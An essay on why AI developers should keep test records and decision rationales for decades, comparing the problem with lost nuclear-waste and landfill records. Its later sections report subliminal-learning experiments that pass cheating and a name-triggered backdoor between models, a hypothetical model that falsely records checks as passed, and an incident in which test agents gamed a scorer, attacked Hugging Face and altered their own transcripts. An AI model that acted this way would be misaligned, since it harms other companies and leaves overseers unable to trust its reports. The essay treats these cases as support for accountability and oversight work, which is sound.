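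Van Luik and colleagues find these figures reassuring, and they do suggest that very few people would die. But the driller's complaint is no weaker because he was the only one killed. If a cheap and reasonably durable record would have warned him, it would be little comfort that his death was unlikely. The low odds are a much better reason for not spending a fortune on a warning than for not leaving one at all. As with the broken glass in the wood, he can ask for a decent attempt to warn him, which doesn't require a field of granite spikes.

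A decent attempt to warn the future need not cost much. The NEA argues that preserving information can be cheap compared with the total cost of a repository, and a 40-page file is cheaper than a monument. The objection about cost therefore applies mainly to large direct messages, which the present generation pays for entirely in advance. A relay costs less at first, but people who never chose to have the waste must pay part of the bill. Belgium has tried to avoid this by creating a local fund for a repository that takes its less radioactive waste. If possible, the fund will spend only its interest, on projects that benefit the community and keep the memory of the site alive.

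The comparison with present needs is also complicated. Money that Congress saves on a marker won't automatically go to people threatened by hurricanes. Counting only the injuries a warning prevents leaves out everything else people might use the records for.

Van Luik and colleagues contrast a sealed repository with threats to human existence, and quote Rees, who names artificial intelligence as a possible source of such threats. They think the two have almost nothing in common, because engineers have already removed nearly all the risk from a repository. An AI developer that wanted to use their argument against keeping records would first have to show that it had removed nearly all the risk from its models. It would also have trouble arguing that records cost too much, since it has already paid for the tests and only needs to keep the results and explain them.

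## How do records and warnings get lost?

Organisations have lost records much simpler than test results, sometimes just before somebody needed them. The Fabrique de Chaux, a lime works in the Swiss Jura, took its limestone from an underground mine and filled some of the empty galleries with waste, including barrels of heavy oil. In 1993 it sold the site to a waste company, which went bankrupt in 1997. The canton's environment agency decided the technical documents weren't worth archiving, and none of them survived. The office responsible for the mine was next to it, but nobody there knew what was in the galleries. Cavers had to go in to find out, and it took until 2007 to remove all the waste, at public expense.

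In 2000 a ceramics company in the same canton also went bankrupt. Its whole archive ended up in the nearest landfill, including the plans of a clay pit. Basel's chemical industry had filled the pit with hazardous waste and had just agreed to clean it up. The chemical company running the pit had not kept a proper register of the waste. In July 2010 a spark from an excavator set off chlorates buried there, and the explosion halted the clean-up for more than a year.

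Both cases come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of information, records, knowledge and memory* (2014), a study of 21 non-nuclear landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States. The main author, Marcos Buser, listed about twenty possible reasons for losing information and checked each site against the list. He relied on interviews with officials and experts, published court proceedings and his own experience of clean-ups.

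Four reasons for the loss applied at all 21 sites: poor or missing records, failure to update them, too little money, and changes of staff. Buser also found that people rarely forget everything about a site and tend to forget the details first. If the same happens with AI records, people in 2065 might know that a developer had worried about a model, but not which test had caused the concern.

In its 2019 report, the NEA concludes that the causes of loss were mostly human and that technical and environmental causes mattered least. That conclusion depends partly on how one classifies the causes. Buser had listed missing and outdated archives as "technical / environmental factors", and under that classification technical causes were present everywhere. The NEA's classification seems better, since a map goes out of date when nobody redraws it.

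Knowledge can be lost even when nobody is careless. When Switzerland changed its federal pensions, officials could retire at 60 on good terms or work five more years for a smaller pension, and large numbers of them left. Within a few years, according to Buser, the armaments company RUAG had lost most of its "living memory", including what its staff knew about decades of dumping ammunition in lakes.

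The NEA also found that information can disappear within decades. But it notes that in many of these cases nobody had tried to preserve the information, so the finding mainly shows how fast neglected records disappear. A well-funded archive with a clear mandate might do much better.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate of loss

These 21 cases can't be used to estimate what share of records survive for 40 years, because they aren't a representative sample. Buser chose them "to highlight the problems of memory loss", from a very large number of sites. Switzerland alone has about 50,000 known sites with pollutants.

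The sites Buser studied are also weaker evidence about why records get lost than they seem. Staff changed at every one of them, but over fifty years staff change everywhere, including at places with excellent records. To find out how much turnover matters, researchers would have to compare these sites with similar ones where the records survived. The true rate of loss could also be higher than anyone suspects, because a forgotten site can't appear in a study until somebody rediscovers it.

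A 2012 survey has similar limits. The NEA asked members of two international groups that work on dismantling nuclear facilities about the consequences and costs of lost information, and received 11 answers. All 11 gave examples of lost or missing records, such as drawings of a plant as built. Nine described losses of memory, for instance when operating staff retired, and five described losses of knowledge, such as difficulty interpreting old documents. One project spent over 25 percent of its duration reconstructing a minimum of critical information. Workers also had to survey the facility for radiation again, exposing them to avoidable doses.

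Eleven answers are too few to establish how often records are lost, and people who have lost records are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. But one project is enough to show that reconstructing lost records can be slow and dangerous, even when the facility still stands and people can measure it. If a developer deleted the only copy of an AI model, nobody could take new measurements of it.

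### Records that survive but don't help

The Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes physical loss, when the paper or disk is gone, from epistemic loss, when the information still exists but nobody can find or understand it. Most of the records found to be missing so far had been destroyed or had never existed.

Hungary's radioactive waste agency, PURAM, discovered this problem at its facility in Püspökszilágy. In the late 1990s it wanted to extend the facility's operating licence. This required a new safety assessment, so a contractor investigated the geology. The geological authority rejected the results because it couldn't tell from them whether the site was suitable. It ordered more work and told PURAM to combine the old information with the new.

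According to the workshop proceedings in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2012), a second contractor then found that some of the old data were unusable because they lacked metadata, the notes on how the data were collected and processed. The contractor couldn't judge how reliable the figures were or work out which measurements earlier researchers had used to reach their conclusions, so it had to repeat some of the measurements and calculations in a programme that ran from 2003 to 2006. PURAM now refuses to pay for an investigation until the contractor has uploaded the data and metadata.

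An AI test result could easily become useless in the same way. A file might show that a model completed 14 of 50 dangerous tasks, but a reader in 2065 would also need to know which version of the model took the test, what tools it had and how many attempts it got.

Records may also leave out what later readers most need because people kept them for another purpose. Swedish farmers traditionally buried cattle killed by anthrax near where they died, to avoid spreading the spores, which can survive in soil for a very long time. When the National Veterinary Institute looked into the history after an outbreak in 2008, it found figures for anthrax cases from 1901 to 1957 but no list of burial places, which anyone digging a foundation would need. In 2010 the institute began searching other archives to identify the farms.

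In other cases the document existed, but the people who needed it didn't look in the office that held it. Leakage from a landfill in Winterthur was reaching the groundwater through old farm drains. The canton's land improvement office had plans of the drains, but for decades the geologists investigating the site didn't think to ask for them.

An inaccurate record can also mislead people. When builders began work on an office complex in Glattbrugg, near Zurich, in 2002, the official register of contaminated sites listed an abandoned petrol station and an oil spill, but the builders dug up a highly carcinogenic coal tar mixture. It came from a plant that had closed in 1963 and had apparently been registered in the wrong place. The plant had been widely known, but 40 years later the landowners, planners and local authorities had found no information about it.

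The Hanford site in Washington State opened in 1943 to make material for the first atomic bombs. Between 1945 and 1975, workers there buried radioactive waste at what then seemed a safe distance from the facilities, and left the ground unmarked so that it wouldn't attract attention. People excavating for another purpose later ran into the waste. Some records had survived, but they were inadequate. This counts against the suggestion that it might be best to leave a waste site unmarked, but only partly, because a deep repository is much harder to hit by accident than a burial ground near the surface.

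### When people read the warning

People can also find a warning, understand it and ignore it. The Japanese village of Aneyoshi obeyed its tsunami stone, which tells people not to build homes below it, but that stone is only one of hundreds along the coast, some more than 600 years old, according to Associated Press' *Tsunami-hit towns forgot warnings from ancestors* (2011).

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *These Century-Old Stone "Tsunami Stones" Dot Japan's Coastline*, many people disregarded or forgot the stones as coastal towns grew and residents came to trust the government's enormous seawalls.

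The stones were there before the walls, so it was reasonable for people to wonder whether the advice still applied. They couldn't tell from a stone that only marked where not to build. If it also recorded how high the water had come, they could compare that with the height of the wall. Engineers who inherit an old warning about an AI model will face the same question whenever somebody adds a new safeguard. Sometimes the warning will be out of date, but they can check only if whoever wrote it explained what had gone wrong and under what conditions.

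The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Markers* (2014) used Japan's tsunami stones to examine how well markers might work on their own. The village of Aneyoshi is a poor test of that because its children learn about the stones at school. It also has only a dozen households, which can move uphill more easily than a town can. According to 99% Invisible, the 2011 tsunami washed some of the stones away, and the few new ones are mostly memorials because Japan now has electronic warnings and marked evacuation routes.

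Even an up-to-date warning with an attentive reader may not prevent a disaster. In June 1961 a chalk quarry collapsed beneath the suburbs of Clamart and Issy-les-Moulineaux, near Paris, killing 21 people. The authorities knew about the quarry and were monitoring it, and an engineer had visited two months earlier.

### Files need more care than stone

A developer's records will be almost entirely digital, and digital files need much more upkeep than a stone does. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* reports that archivists must keep converting documents to current formats, because old files become unreadable when the software changes. Conversion can introduce mistakes, as seems to have happened when the US Justice Department released emails connected with the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Cloud services such as Google Docs may hold a detailed history of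 a document's drafts, but an archivist may be unable to extract it without the original passwords.

Some records never reach an archive. Officials increasingly make decisions in chat apps. The article mentions American cabinet members who discussed military plans on Signal and reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, used disappearing WhatsApp messages. An AI company that discussed a release the same way might keep every test result and still lose the reasons for its decision, even if nobody meant to hide them.

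Storing more files doesn't solve the problem either. The US National Archives added 463 terabytes of electronic records to its permanent collection in 2024. Jason Baron, its former director of litigation, says that people who request government records under the Freedom of Information Act often wait years for a complete response, and in some cases more than a decade. Future readers may have an easier time, because machine learning can already help find relevant documents that a keyword search would miss, but it can't recover information that was never recorded.

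Joie Springer, an expert from UNESCO's Memory of the World Programme who advised the NEA, called it a major misunderstanding to assume that digitising something preserves it. Digital information stays accessible only if somebody keeps paying to maintain it. A company would have to pay for staff and storage decades after it stopped earning anything from the model.

### How much would three copies help?

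The obvious precaution is to keep several copies. If each copy had an 80 percent chance of surviving each decade (an invented figure, since no study provides a real one), the chance of a single copy lasting 50 years would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.67³, or about 30 percent, so the chance that at least one survives would be about 70 percent.

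That calculation assumes the copies are independent, meaning that losing one doesn't make losing the others more likely. Three copies held by one company are not independent. Storing them on three continents would protect the other two from a fire in one building, but a bankruptcy, a new retention policy or a lost encryption key could destroy or lock all three at once. The two Swiss companies lost their archives through bankruptcy, and they might well have also lost any copies kept in another of their own buildings.

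Suppose the company has a 90 percent chance each decade of continuing to look after its archive, and the rest of the risk affects each copy separately, so that any one copy still has an 80 percent chance of surviving each decade. The probability that at least one of the three copies lasts 50 years then falls from 70 percent to about 54 percent. Extra copies within the company would help a little, but they couldn't raise it above 59 percent, the chance that the company keeps looking after the archive for 50 years. To do better, the company would have to give copies to custodians (bodies that hold records on behalf of later readers) with different owners, budgets and computer systems.

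Checking copies and replacing lost ones helps even more than making additional copies. If three independent custodians compared their copies every ten years and replaced any that had disappeared, the record would be lost only if all three copies failed in the same decade. On the original figures, its chance of lasting 50 years would rise to about 96 percent. Without these checks, it would take nine copies to do as well. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency makes a similar distinction in a workshop table of threats to records and possible remedies. It recommends keeping archives in different places to protect against war and natural disasters, but a long-term mandate with clear responsibilities to protect against people doing the job badly.

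Extra copies don't help with epistemic loss, because every copy has the same gaps. If PURAM had kept its old data in three countries, the contractor would have found the same unexplained figures in each. An outsider could find such gaps by trying to use a company's records while the people who made them are still there to answer questions.

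## Which AI risks would later generations still need to know about?

Maintaining records for decades costs enough that a developer could reasonably ask whether anyone will need them. Nuclear waste agencies can easily say yes, because the waste will remain dangerous, and in the same place, for longer than anyone can plan. But an AI model from 2026 may interest only historians by 2036.

### How far the comparison with nuclear waste holds

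A repository stays where it is, so planners can mark the site and restrict drilling nearby. A closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, also has a location in a loose sense. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from one website alone. Nobody knows where all the copies are, so there is no obvious place for a marker. OpenAI could attach a warning to the original files, but people who modify and republish the model may leave it out.

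Radioactive waste decays on a schedule that physicists can calculate. The file that holds a model's parameters doesn't decay, and an undamaged copy will be identical in 2065. In this respect later generations will be better off than people who inherit a waste repository, because they can test the model itself as often as they like. But people rarely leave models unchanged. Casper and colleagues report that users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of data, can bring out dangerous behaviour. A warning about the original model could therefore be wrong about later versions, because somebody may have fixed the fault or made it worse.

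Engineers who fill a nuclear waste repository know roughly what they are putting into it and have a theory of what will happen underground, though they can be badly wrong, as officials at Maxey Flats were about plutonium. AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers still have no practical theory that predicts which abilities will emerge from which training data. An honest warning from a developer might therefore describe something its staff had seen a few times and couldn't explain. This is a good reason to pass on the observations as well as the conclusion, since later people may understand the observations better.

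Someone who learns about a repository can avoid it by drilling elsewhere, but the woman born in 2040 may be unable to avoid a harmful AI system if her bank or hospital uses it. A warning would then help her only if it reached the people who maintain, buy or regulate the system and they acted on it, which they might not do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that an update to an open-weight model works only if the developers who have built on the model choose to adopt it.

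Asbestos may be a closer comparison than nuclear waste. Builders put it into many ordinary buildings, most of the people inside can't remove it themselves, and a plumber who doesn't know it is there can release the fibres by drilling into a wall. He needs a record for each building and a habit of checking it, rather than a single monument. Even this comparison understates the problem, because AI models can also spread through downloads.

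### Old models in use

Released model weights could remain a hazard for later generations because developers can't recall them. People already do serious harm with models they have altered. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The idea that anyone will still be using a 2026 model in 2065 is conjecture, because capable open-weight language models have existed for only a few years and there is no long record of their use. Somebody might keep an old model because it is free and works offline, or because a factory's control software depends on it and nobody wants to change that software. But most people will presumably prefer something better.

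### Traits that pass between models

A flaw could also outlast the model in which it first appeared. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. The researchers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train the student on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked to name its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's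 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open-weight model Qwen, they found it for only four animals, and a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. The teacher and student apparently have to come from the same original model.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more worrying traits than a fondness for cats. In one experiment, they altered a teacher model so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it couldn't win fairly, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on that teacher's lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without this training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with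 men's. This is a simple backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it.

These experiments show that the effect exists, but not that it matters much outside a laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the model, and only when the add-on was a suitable size. Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so their results don't answer this objection. Only a year or so after the discovery, a missing record already makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the objection applies to the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes models for customers.

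The effect also depended on context. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a standard opening instruction that named the model as Qwen. When they kept that instruction for the test, the model mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. With an instruction that named ChatGPT instead, it did so in about 20 percent. A trait this sensitive to wording may be less likely to spread, but also easier to overlook. A tester in 2050 who didn't know the wording used in training could wrongly conclude that the model didn't have the trait.

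A trait would probably have to pass through many generations of models to reach 2065, and the chess experiment measured only one handover. The student took on slightly more than half of the difference between the untrained model and the teacher, which always tried to cheat. If each later generation kept the same share, only about 4 percent of the difference would remain after five generations. A trait might last longer if training also rewarded it, as it could reward cheating that nobody noticed, but this is speculation.

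Records could help developers stop a trait from spreading. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing subliminal learning require developers to know which trait the teacher might pass on. A company in 2040 would know what to look for if somebody had recorded that an ancestor of its model tended to cheat. It might also have to check for similar traits. In experiments with colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also picked up traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

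Better training may eventually make such precautions unnecessary. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a new method substantially reduced the transfer of unwanted traits while preserving much of what the student model was supposed to learn. But anyone who inherits a model from 2026 will still need to know whether its developer used such a method.

### Getting used to a known flaw

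An organisation can also make a flaw last by building its work around it. Suppose a government agency starts using a model to sort disability claims in 2028. Its managers know that the model underrates claims in poor English, so they have staff check those claims by hand. Ten years later the managers have left, and several other offices rely on the model's scores. Someone looking for savings ends the checks because nobody remembers what they were for. In 2065 the agency could turn down the woman's claim because of a flaw that its managers knew about before she was born.

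This is also conjecture, since no agency has used a modern language model for nearly that long. But older software provides a precedent. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, and in 1999 organisations worldwide were still searching their systems for the dates. Those organisations could read the old code and see what was wrong. An engineer reading a model's parameters would learn far less, so she would depend more on what earlier staff had written down. In this example, the important record is the agency's reason for checking some claims by hand, which the model's developer may never have known.

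### The case that AI warnings expire

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think AI warnings go out of date too quickly to be worth keeping. By 2065 engineers may have learned to defend against anything a model from 2026 can do. A warning that one model has a dangerous ability is also no longer useful once every model has it, which can happen fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent tests.

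The sceptic could also point to how quickly scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles resembling simple video games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.50 percent when the test was released in March 2026. The scoring penalises extra moves heavily, so a model that needs ten times as many as a capable human gets only 1 percent for that level. Under the same scoring, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September with the foundation's standard test software, and 99.9 percent with software that let it use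 OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks.

Even the March result changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* originally reported a best score of 0.37 percent, for a Google model. The April revision of the paper ranked an Anthropic model first, with 0.50 percent.

Predictions became outdated just as quickly. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after learning to solve the games. But Astra, when run with the software that gave it OpenAI's features, needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

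These scores may exaggerate how much the models improved in general. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, and The Decoder reports that the model gained much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games. Even so, the claim in March that the best models were hopeless at these games was badly out of date by September. Most statements about what "the best models" can or can't do probably aren't worth preserving as warnings.

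### Evidence that keeps its value

Evidence about a particular model, by contrast, can stay relevant after newer models appear. The Anthropic model's March score still describes how it performed under the conditions of that test, whatever Astra did in September. If people in 2065 are running a descendant of a 2026 open-weight model, the original test results will matter to them even if newer models are far more advanced.

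Like PURAM's geological data, those results will be useful only with notes on how the developer obtained them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a retest of GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, which the official test had discarded, and the other summarised old material to save space. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the official score as 7.8 percent and OpenAI's as 38.3 percent. That is nearly a fivefold increase, not the threefold one in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not be directly comparable, but the model was the same in both tests. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, provided that testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

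A reader in 2065 who found only the figure of 7.8 percent would underestimate the model. The developer might too, if somebody later connected the same model to better software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers raised a model's score on one game from zero to 97.1 percent by giving it specially designed software, although the same software didn't help at all on another game. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous therefore stays reliable longer than evidence that it can't, which better software can overturn.

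Evidence about why a company accepted a risk hardly goes out of date, and it includes statements that are themselves outdated. Suppose a developer released a model in March 2026 partly because the best models were scoring below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. By September, that reasoning would look naive. To judge it fairly, a later reader would need to know what the scores were in March and how quickly the developer's staff expected them to rise. An archivist who kept only current information would have discarded those records.

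So the sceptic is right about much of what developers publish, and about the dangers of models that nobody uses or builds on any more. The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to results for models still in use, or to the reasons for releasing them.

### Decades instead of millennia

Nothing known about AI hazards calls for planning as far ahead as a nuclear repository requires. Old models, inherited traits and an organisation's habits could plausibly cause trouble for decades, but nobody has given a good reason to think any of them will matter in the year 12,000. The woman would need the developer's warning to last at most 39 years.

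The future reader is much more likely to find that the company has closed, that its files need obsolete software, or that nobody recorded how the tests worked than to struggle with the language. She will have no difficulty reading English from 2026, so she doesn't face the problem that concerned planners who worried about how language would change over 10,000 years.

Several of these problems could occur together. Astra scored 99.9 percent using an OpenAI service that preserves the model's reasoning between moves in a form ARC Prize couldn't read. To repeat the test in 2065, somebody would need both the model and that service. If OpenAI had closed without passing them on, people would have the score but no way to check it. An open-weight model would be easier to retest, though somebody would still have to get the old software running.

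The NEA advises waste agencies to arrange for their records while they are still planning the repository and have the money. An agency may have decades to do this, since a repository takes that long to build and fill. An AI developer can replace a model within months, and the people who tested it soon move on to the next one. They could begin forgetting the test conditions almost immediately, even though the file formats may remain readable for years.

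### Could AI read the old records?

Later readers will probably have much better tools than today's. An AI system might convert obsolete files, rewrite old code for new machines and search a million lines of test logs in an afternoon. Astra can already work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which suggests that later systems might be able to make sense of a badly organised archive. If a developer can't predict what later people will ask, it may be better to keep more raw material and rely on their tools to sort through it.

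But such tools could hide the gaps in an archive. Even a very capable system couldn't determine from the 7.8 percent figure alone whether the testers had discarded the model's reasoning. It might produce a fluent guess that a reader could mistake for something in the archive.

AI systems are also creating records that people will struggle to interpret. Astra kept notes on its games in its own shorthand, and one begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". The testers had the game in front of them, so they could work out that this recorded a level and the position of part of a mechanism. Without the game, a later reader might not understand the note, even with an AI system's help.

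The system that reads the archive could also be a descendant of the model under investigation. If it had inherited the model's fault, it might overlook the evidence of that fault. Nobody has demonstrated this, but the woman could reduce the risk by having systems from unrelated families read the same records. To choose them, she would need to know which models had been trained on the output of which others.

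## What would an AI developer have to keep, and for how long?

An AI developer could write its own version of the nuclear agencies' Key Information File for each model it releases, and keep the most useful original records that support it. Choosing those records would be harder than it is for a nuclear waste repository, because the developer may have to describe a fault it doesn't understand.

Suppose the developer in the woman's case tested its model in 2026 by having it order medicines for a simulated hospital ward. Before each order, the model had to check the dose against the patient's notes. In 9 of 400 runs, a software error kept interrupting the check, but the model still wrote that the dose had passed. The developer's public summary mentioned only "rare errors in long tasks". In 2065, a descendant of the model used in a hospital records a check that it never completed, and the woman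 receives a dangerous dose.

### The records behind one test result

On its own, "9 of 400" would be no more useful to a later reader than PURAM's unexplained geological data. The developer should record which version of the model took the test, since developers often test several before a release and the public version may behave differently. It should also keep the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the settings, which made such a difference on ARC-AGI-3. It should keep the scoring rule too, because the rule can hide a fault completely. A scorer that looked only at the final order would have counted as a success any run in which the model invented a check but happened to choose the right dose.

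Even then, she would need the transcripts to tell whether the model had made up the result or lost track of what it had done. Transcripts are the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did in each run. The difference matters to an engineer because a reminder might help a model that loses track but probably wouldn't stop one that invents results to finish a task.

The developer should keep the 391 uneventful runs as well, so that someone looking for the cause can compare them with the other nine. It should also keep records of tests that found nothing. Otherwise, a reader who finds no result for a particular danger won't know whether the model passed the test or nobody ran it.

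Incident logs cover what went wrong outside the planned tests, whether in training, inside the company or after release. Suppose a clinic complained in 2027 that the model had recorded a check it never made. Without a log entry for the complaint, a reader might reasonably dismiss the nine runs as a quirk of the simulation. The entry should give the time, the model version and what the company did in response. If staff write only that they "resolved" the complaint, later engineers can't tell whether the company changed the model or just the clinic's software.

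The developer also needs to keep its safety argument, the reasoning that leads from the test results to the claim that the model is safe enough. Perhaps it argued that a false check was tolerable because a pharmacist would look at every order. Pharmacists might have done so in 2026 but not by 2048, when the hospital stopped paying them to do it. Someone would need the written argument, not just the verdict of "low risk", to see that its main assumption had failed.

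The decision rationale should cover the options the company rejected as well as the one it chose. Suppose two engineers asked for a three-month delay, and a manager suggested offering the model only through the company's own servers. If the record omits those options, the company can later claim it had no realistic alternative. If it omits the objections, a reader may assume that nobody saw the problem.

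If a company records dissent, staff who expect strangers to read their objections may soften them or raise them in unrecorded conversations instead, and the company's lawyers may encourage this. The company could let people file objections in their own words and keep them sealed for some years, but it would probably still lose some candour. People may also be less honest in minutes written for an archive than in the messages they sent on the day, so some of those messages are worth keeping too.

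Finally, the set should include the model's ancestry: which models it came from, and which models' output its developer used to train it.

### What the Hugging Face logs revealed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually good evidence of what outsiders can learn from a developer's logs. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

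OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The logs showed that about 1,200 of them used a shared message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The transcripts also suggested why the agents did it. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but didn't use it because they thought the program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got an answer in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

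So a false belief about a test helped cause an attack on another company, and Hugging Face's own server logs would hardly have shown that. The agents' written reasoning also showed that they realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already spent several hours on the message board quickly joined the attack anyway. With this kind of evidence, the woman could find out whether the model had forgotten her check or invented it.

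### What was missing a few weeks later

The investigators started work less than three weeks after the attack, and the records already had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. They tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's actions. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR never found out why.

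The agents had tampered with some of the records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found places where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The cases it found were small, obvious experiments, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A developer should therefore keep logs where the model under test can't alter them, and should tell later readers how well it protected them.

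Some information was present but easy to misread. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" in the messages for a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They could return to the building and question OpenAI's researchers, nine of whom they interviewed in some depth. A reader in 2065, unable to question those researchers, would need a glossary that somebody had already written.

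The choice of records also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR raised the limits of this selection, OpenAI applied a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of them already in the first set. METR writes that its return visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. A developer that archived only the runs it already considered suspicious would probably leave out evidence of problems it had missed.

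There was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, METR also considered whether it might be covering for them. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. The woman might face a similar situation if a descendant of the faulty model read the archive for her.

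OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that it disclosed every removal that was important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that some of its wording was influenced by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

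That criticism is fair, but the investigation still established a great deal, and it could do so only because OpenAI had kept the raw transcripts. If a company kept only its final report, later readers would have nothing to check it against.

### Proving that the records still exist

A developer could promise to keep its records and then quietly change or delete them. A standard way to detect changes is to compute a hash, a short string of characters that a program produces from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The developer could publish the hash of its archive on the day of release without revealing what the archive contained. In 2065 someone could compute the archive's hash again and check whether it matched the published one.

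A matching hash would show that nobody had altered the archive since 2026, but not that its contents were true or complete then. If an agent had falsified a transcript before the developer computed the hash, the false version would still match.

Publishing a hash doesn't stop the developer from deleting the file either, so somebody has to ask for the records periodically. The developer could divide its archive into a million pieces and give an auditor a hash of each. Every year the auditor would request 60 pieces at random. If the developer had lost 5 percent of the archive, the chance that all 60 would still be there is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 percent, so the auditor would discover the loss about 95 times out of 100. If it had lost only one piece in a thousand, that would fall to about 6 times out of 100, and the auditor would almost certainly miss the deletion of a single embarrassing memo.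 The auditor should therefore request the decision rationale and the safety argument every time, and use random checks for the bulk of the logs.

Checking that the archive was complete to begin with is harder, but METR's method is a useful model. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The method worked because two systems had recorded the same events separately. An auditor could similarly take 100 complaints from a developer's customers and count how many appear in the developer's incident log.

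### When the model itself has to survive

Transcripts show what a model did in the situations somebody thought to test. Suppose that in 2064 a doctor suspects the false checks happen mainly when a patient's notes are in two languages. If nobody tested the model on such notes in 2026, the old transcripts won't help her. With the original weights and working software to run them, she could run that test herself.

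The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and made it unavailable even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do so again.

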